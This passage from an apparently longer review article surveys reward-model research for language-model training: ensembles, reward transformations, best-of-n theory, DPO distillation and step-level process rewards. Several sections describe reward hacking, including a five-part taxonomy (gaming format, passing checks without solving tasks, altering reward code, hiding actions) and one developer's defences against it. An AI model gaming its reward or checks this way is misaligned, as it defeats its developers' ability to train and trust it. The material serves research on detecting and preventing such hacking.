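The two papers also differ on the best rule. The mean failed for Coste and colleagues when the labels were noisy, but in *Helping or Herding?* it was usually the best rule or close to it. Small reward models with noisy labels vary more, which makes cautious rules more useful. This fits the results on the Reddit task, where the cautious rules did slightly better for the smallest models.

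*Helping or Herding?* uses models that are tiny by today's standards, and automatic judges scored all the results, without any human ratings of the final responses. Its best method is also impractical for the largest models, because hardly anyone would pretrain one five times. The nearest substitute is to combine models from different developers, but that may bring less variety than it seems to, since Afrin and Shihab cite evidence that large models from different families often fail in the same places.

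### Cheaper ensembles and edited reward models

Much of the later work tries to get the benefits of an ensemble from one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives a single reward model three outputs, each with its own score. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy parts of a reward model several times, train the copies together and then average them back into one ordinary model. In their tests on a small model, this method beat ensembles of four, but the larger judge's score still rose and then fell.

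Sun and colleagues train a reward model to give each response a mean and a spread instead of a single score. They lower the reward of a response when its distribution overlaps heavily with those of other responses. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their model was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 84.8% for an ensemble of five that used five times the compute. In RLHF, the policy improved for longer before it began to get worse. Even so, *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the predominant way to measure a reward model's uncertainty.

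The rules for combining scores now have a common theory as well. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula for a cautious reward:

cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

Here r stands for each score that the models give a response, and β is again the weight of the drift penalty. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and as β approaches zero it gives the minimum. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus variance/(2β). With β = 1, rice answer A gets 1.8, D gets 0.6 and C gets 4.8. The formula corrects for the answer that one model scored too high but, like the older rules, not for the one that all five scored too high.

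Correcting an error that reward models share requires knowledge they lack. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, supplied it through 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a sound answer and a flawed one designed to look as good. Two lawyers drafted or revised the sound answers to the legal and professional questions. Eight public reward models preferred the sound answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, but one of them did so only 21% of the time when the flawed answer left out necessary caveats.

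Such a model turns a response into a list of numbers, then adds them up with fixed weights to get a score. To repair it, Liu and colleagues take the pairs that the model gets wrong and calculate the average difference between the numbers for the flawed answers and those for the sound ones. They then change the weights so that this difference has little or no effect on the score. This raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by 21.1 percentage points without any retraining. The repair works only for flaws that someone has already identified, and a policy in training may find others.

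### Guarding tasks with automatic checks

Developers now train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, such as code that has to pass tests. This training doesn't use a learned reward model, but models can still hack the reward. *RH-Detect* (2026), a collection of examples for testing hack detectors, distinguishes five forms of hacking: gaming the length or format of a response, passing a check without solving the task, exploiting the environment, changing the code that calculates the reward, and hiding what the model has done.

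Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes in detail the company's defences against reward hacking in Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters and downloadable weights. For programming tasks, Reflection tested submitted code in a separate environment so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests, and removed later versions of the code that might contain the solution. Another model inspected submissions that passed, and any it classed as hacks got a reward of zero. For command-line tasks, Reflection also built an agent that tried to earn full marks without doing the work, and discarded every task on which the agent succeeded.

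Reflection used ensembles in a different role, to screen tasks for flaws. For programming tasks, it ran a judge model three times on each criterion and rejected the task if any run found a fault, which is equivalent to taking the minimum of the three scores. For office tasks, the model that wrote them and the model that first judged them came from the same family, so Reflection added three votes from a different family. Only about 42% of the office tasks passed.

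No program can check whether a conversation is helpful, so Reflection still used a reward model to judge helpfulness by comparing two answers. In the first attempt, quality peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model's errors. Reflection switched to stronger judges and added penalties for long answers and needless follow-up questions. It also collected new human ratings of the latest responses every two weeks to recalibrate its judges. By the end, its automatic judge predicted that Beam would beat a rival model, GLM 5.2, in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

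## How should a reward be shaped before a model is trained on it?

An ensemble is meant to produce better scores, but developers can also keep the scores they have and change how strongly training responds to them. In ordinary RLHF, an extra point counts the same whether it makes a bad answer acceptable or slightly raises the score of an answer that was already very good.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang, Nagpal and colleagues stated a goal explicitly and derived a different rule from it. Zihao Wang of the University of Chicago led the work during an internship at Google DeepMind.

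### Diminishing returns

The goal is a policy that answers as the starting policy would if it gave only good responses. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each response should be proportional to

old probability × probability that the response is good

RLHF makes a response's new probability proportional to its old probability × e^(u/β), where u is the reward used in training and β sets the penalty for moving away from the old model. If β = 1 and u is the log of the probability that the response is good, the result is the old model's distribution conditioned on the response being good. A smaller β makes the preference for good responses stronger, and a larger β makes it weaker.

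Since only differences between scores mean anything, Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response to the same prompt. The probability of that is sigmoid(r − r_ref), so the reward becomes

u = log sigmoid(r − r_ref)

They call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation. When r is well below the reference, u rises by almost the same amount as r, but it levels off just under zero once r is well above the reference.

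Suppose raters prefer one response to the reference response 99% of the time, and prefer a second response to the same reference 99.9% of the time. The odds are 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, so with β = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first by about 10. With transformed rewards, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so the tenfold shift would mostly amplify noise.

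In the rice example, the sound answer A scores 2 and the dangerous answer C wrongly scores 5. With A as the reference, the results are:

| β | Share of C, raw rewards | Real worth, raw rewards | Share of C, transformed | Real worth, transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.34 | 2% | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.23 | 5% | 1.68 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.00 | 20% | 1.55 |

Part of the improvement comes from shrinking the rewards, which makes the policy drift less. But the transformation also helps when the amount of drift is the same. At a KL divergence of 0.20, the average real worth is 1.68 with transformed rewards and 1.50 with raw ones.

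The transformation never changes the order of the scores, so C still ranks first and becomes more common once the penalty is weak enough. For the same reason, best-of-n with a single reward model picks the same response with or without the transformation.

### Being good at two things

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and usually add up the scores of two reward models. This lets a high score for one make up for a low score for the other. Wang and colleagues instead use the probability that a response is good in both respects. If the two judgements are independent, this probability is the product of the two separate probabilities. The log of that product is the sum of the transformed rewards, so adding them works like a logical AND.

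Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two goals, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Multiplying the odds gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first and 45/55 × 99 = 81 for the second, so the two tie on raw reward. The probability of beating the reference on both goals is 0.81 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so with β = 1 the transformed rewards favour the first by a factor of 1.8.

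The independence assumption matters because two separately trained reward models can't distinguish cases where the same raters give both verdicts from cases where different raters do. Suppose half of raters find a response helpful and half find it harmless. If the judgements are independent, a quarter of raters find it both. If the raters who find it helpful are the same ones who find it harmless, half find it both, and if the two groups don't overlap, none do.

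Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, with reward models of 220 million parameters and a small PaLM 2 policy. For harmlessness, the reference was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the same prompt. A larger T5 model and a prompted PaLM 2 model both rated the policies trained on transformed rewards as better at every level of drift. These policies produced fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also relied much less on two shortcuts, writing lists and telling users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

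When training for both goals, the researchers counted a response as a win if it beat the starting policy's median on each. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw rewards, both in RLHF and in best-of-n with up to 191 samples. The policy drifts little in best-of-n, so the gain there probably comes from the AND effect. In RLHF with a weak penalty, the raw rewards also led to reward hacking, and the transformed sum's advantage grew.

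The transformation needs both of its steps. Subtracting the reference alone has no effect, because the reference is the same for every response to a prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference did worse than using raw rewards, since a raw score of zero may be easy to beat on one prompt and out of reach on another. The method therefore needs a well-chosen reference. For two goals, the researchers used the median in best-of-n and the 75th percentile for helpfulness in RLHF. They concede that these choices are probably not the best.

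### A version from economics

Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero of the London School of Economics led the work on *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025), and Nagpal was second author. They and their colleagues took a similar idea from economics, starting from the Inada conditions, under which more bread is worth a great deal to someone who is starving and almost nothing to someone with plenty. Their preferred version replaces the reward r with log(r − τ + 1) above a threshold τ and with 2(r − τ) below it, where the factor of 2 doubles the penalty for falling short.

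They applied this only to the harmlessness score, using models with 2 billion parameters. A larger Gemma model judged 55% of the harmlessness comparisons to be ties and preferred the new policy in 75% of the rest. For helpfulness, the figure was 52%. The policy trained on raw rewards had learned to give some absurd replies, such as telling a user who asked how to test a surge protector that it was an AI language model and not a doctor.

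The diminishing returns from the logarithm contributed little. Removing the logarithm lowered the win rate from 75% to 65% for harmlessness but raised it from 52% to 60% for helpfulness. Without the doubled penalty, the helpfulness win rate fell to 7%, because the policy kept evading questions. This is odd, since a weaker penalty for harm should make a policy less evasive. It suggests that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

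The best threshold in their search was zero for every prompt. They call their approach more principled than a reference that depends on the prompt, but that claim is hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, in which zero has no fixed meaning. A fixed threshold of zero failed for Wang and colleagues.

### Rewards for best-of-n

The right shape for a reward also depends on how the system will choose its responses. In *InfAlign* (2024), Ananth Balashankar, Ziteng Sun and colleagues consider policies that will later go through a procedure such as best-of-n. They prove that for any such procedure, ordinary RLHF with some transformed reward gives the best policy.

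Their practical method samples 100 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, then replaces a response's score with the share of those samples it beats, counting ties as half. In the rice example, A's score becomes 0.74 and C's becomes 0.995, so C's lead shrinks from 3 points to about a quarter of a point.

The method then applies a second transformation. For best-of-4, the reward is e^(10c), where c is the share. This puts most of the weight on the very best responses, the opposite of what Wang and colleagues do. The user sees only the best of the four, so some bad attempts don't matter if another is good. For attackers who repeat a harmful request until they get an answer, the researchers use −e^(−10c), which concentrates on the worst responses. Compared with the best existing methods, win rates rose by up to 3% for helpfulness, 8% for summaries and 5% for harmlessness under repeated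 attack, as judged by a larger PaLM 2 model.

To compare best-of-n with RLHF fairly, researchers need to know how far it drifts from the starting policy. Many, including Coste and colleagues in their work on ensembles, have used the formula

KL divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this gives 1.84. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. If a policy has just two equally likely responses, the true value never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. In the rice example, the formula gives 0.64 for the best of 4, where the true value is 0.46, and 3.17 for the best of 64, where the true value is 1.86.

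The formula is nearly exact when the samples are almost certain to differ. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. With n = 16 and δ = 1 in 10,000, the error is at most 0.05. The formula therefore works for long answers, but for short ones it can make best-of-n look much worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the probability of the chosen response. In their examples, this estimate is close to the true value.

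### Giving DPO a target

DPO works without a reward model, so it has no separate score to reshape. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can go wrong. Adam Fisch led the work, and Nagpal was sixth of eight authors.

If each pair of responses has only one label, DPO can always reduce its loss by making the losing response less likely. The loss is lowest when the loser's probability reaches zero, provided the winner's stays above zero. The policy can therefore make the winner very unlikely too and produce responses that appear nowhere in the data. A larger β slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

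Fisch and colleagues first train a reward model, then train the policy to match the differences between the reward model's scores. If response A scores one point more than response B and β = 1, A should become e (about 2.7) times more likely relative to B, and no more. Unlike reinforcement learning, this doesn't require sampling new responses during training.

To test it, they treated one reward model as the truth and built sets of summary pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. The distilled policies beat DPO when longer summaries won at most half the time. An ensemble of five reward models generally did best. The researchers had trained its members on data with different length biases so that they wouldn't all share the same error. Shared errors are the main weakness of ensembles, and this method avoids them only for a bias that developers already know about.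 An ensemble of checkpoints from a single training run didn't help.

On helpfulness data without an added bias, the ensemble method beat the starting policy 65.8% of the time, slightly more than DPO's 64.2%.

### Rewarding progress

All these methods score a finished response. In a long mathematical solution, a score at the end doesn't show which step went wrong. An outcome reward model judges only the final answer, while a process reward model scores each step.

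*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) reports that reward models are clearly better at choosing the best of 500 solutions when they are trained on step-by-step feedback. But people had to label the steps, which is expensive. Later researchers estimated the value of a step by having a model complete the solution many times from that point and counting the correct answers. Using these estimates as rewards in reinforcement learning improved accuracy by only 1% to 2%.

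In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Amrith Setlur and Nagpal, who were equal first authors, and their colleagues argue that the reward for a step should be the change it makes in the chance of success. Suppose a step lowers one partial solution's chance from 60% to 55%, while another step raises a different solution's chance from 30% to 50%. A search that kept only the solution with the highest chance would keep the first, although its latest step was a mistake. They add the changes, −5 and +20 points, to the usual estimates with an adjustable weight, so that promising new approaches are more likely to survive.

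Rewarding each step for the change in the chance of success also means that padding a solution earns nothing extra. If the chance goes from 30% to 50%, then to 45%, then to 100% when the answer is correct, the changes add up to 70 points, which is the final result minus the starting chance. Every other route to a correct answer earns the same total. If each step earned the chance itself, a longer solution could earn more. In some of the researchers' runs with that kind of reward, where a strong model was used to measure the chance, the policy only rephrased the question.

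The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution. If the policy finishes it, changes in that chance add nothing to reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithm already takes them into account. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a separate model, which they call the prover. A very weak prover fails whatever the step and a very strong one succeeds, so their results don't distinguish good steps from bad.

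One way to get a suitable prover is to give the policy several attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Suppose a step raises the policy's chance of success on a single attempt from 10% to 20%. With 4 attempts, the chance rises from 34% to 59%, which is a much clearer signal. With 32 attempts, it rises only from 97% to 99.9%, which is a very weak signal.

In the researchers' theory, a good prover separates the policy's steps clearly without ranking them too differently from the policy. It doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. In their search experiments, the best prover for a 27-billion-parameter policy was a 9-billion-parameter model.

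They trained models called process advantage verifiers to predict these changes, and tested them on the MATH benchmark with Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the search, the system extended several partial solutions one step at a time and kept the best. This was over 8% more accurate than using an outcome reward model to choose among complete solutions. According to the abstract, it also needed 1.5 to 5 times less compute. The results section reports 10 times less for the two smaller models and 5 times less for the largest, when matching the accuracy of choosing the best of 128 complete solutions.

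They tried reinforcement learning only on models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The new rewards gave over 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone and needed 5 to 6 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy. The trained policies also solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

### Process and outcome rewards since then

Later theory supports rewarding changes in the chance of success but casts doubt on whether step-by-step feedback is essential. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that changes in any policy's chance of success can serve as an optimal process reward, while rewarding the chances themselves may lead to a worse policy. This is compatible with the need for a well-chosen prover, because the prover affects how quickly training finds a good policy, not which policy is best.

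They also prove that, if the data cover the relevant steps well enough, learning from outcomes needs no more data than learning from steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. A sixfold saving could easily fall within that factor, so the theorem is consistent with the practical gains that Setlur and colleagues found.

A process reward model is still a learned model, so it makes errors that the model trained on it can exploit. The argument about padding holds only if the estimated changes are exact. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as sparse but reliable when the checker is trustworthy, and process rewards as more informative but open to bias and hacking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off.

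Researchers disagree most clearly about how to reward solutions that end in a wrong answer. Setlur and colleagues reward the good steps in them, because those steps may lead to a correct solution later. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such bonuses can teach a model to write fluent but incorrect reasoning. Its method takes each wrong solution's bonus and subtracts the average bonus of the wrong solutions to the same problem. This preserves the ranking among wrong solutions but makes their bonuses average zero.

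Measuring progress is hardest on the problems where it would help most. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) applies the method of Setlur and colleagues, with four attempts per prover, to training where the policy earns no reward. If the policy's chance of success is zero from every step, it is also zero with four attempts, so this prover detects no progress either. *RLVP* (2026) recommends using the outcome reward alone when partial progress is out of reach. It argues that automatic checkers are better at spotting forbidden actions than at confirming progress, and uses them to penalise bad actions along the way.

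Another limit is that estimating the chance of success takes many attempts from each point. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that this is feasible for text but not for a robot that can't return to an earlier state at will.

However, training a model to check steps has become much cheaper. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters judges each step and then the final answer, but receives a reward only for judging the final answer correctly. After training on 3,200 solutions without step labels, it scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning. It outscored every other trained process reward model in the comparison, as well as prompted versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus, but scored lower than OpenAI's older o1-mini.
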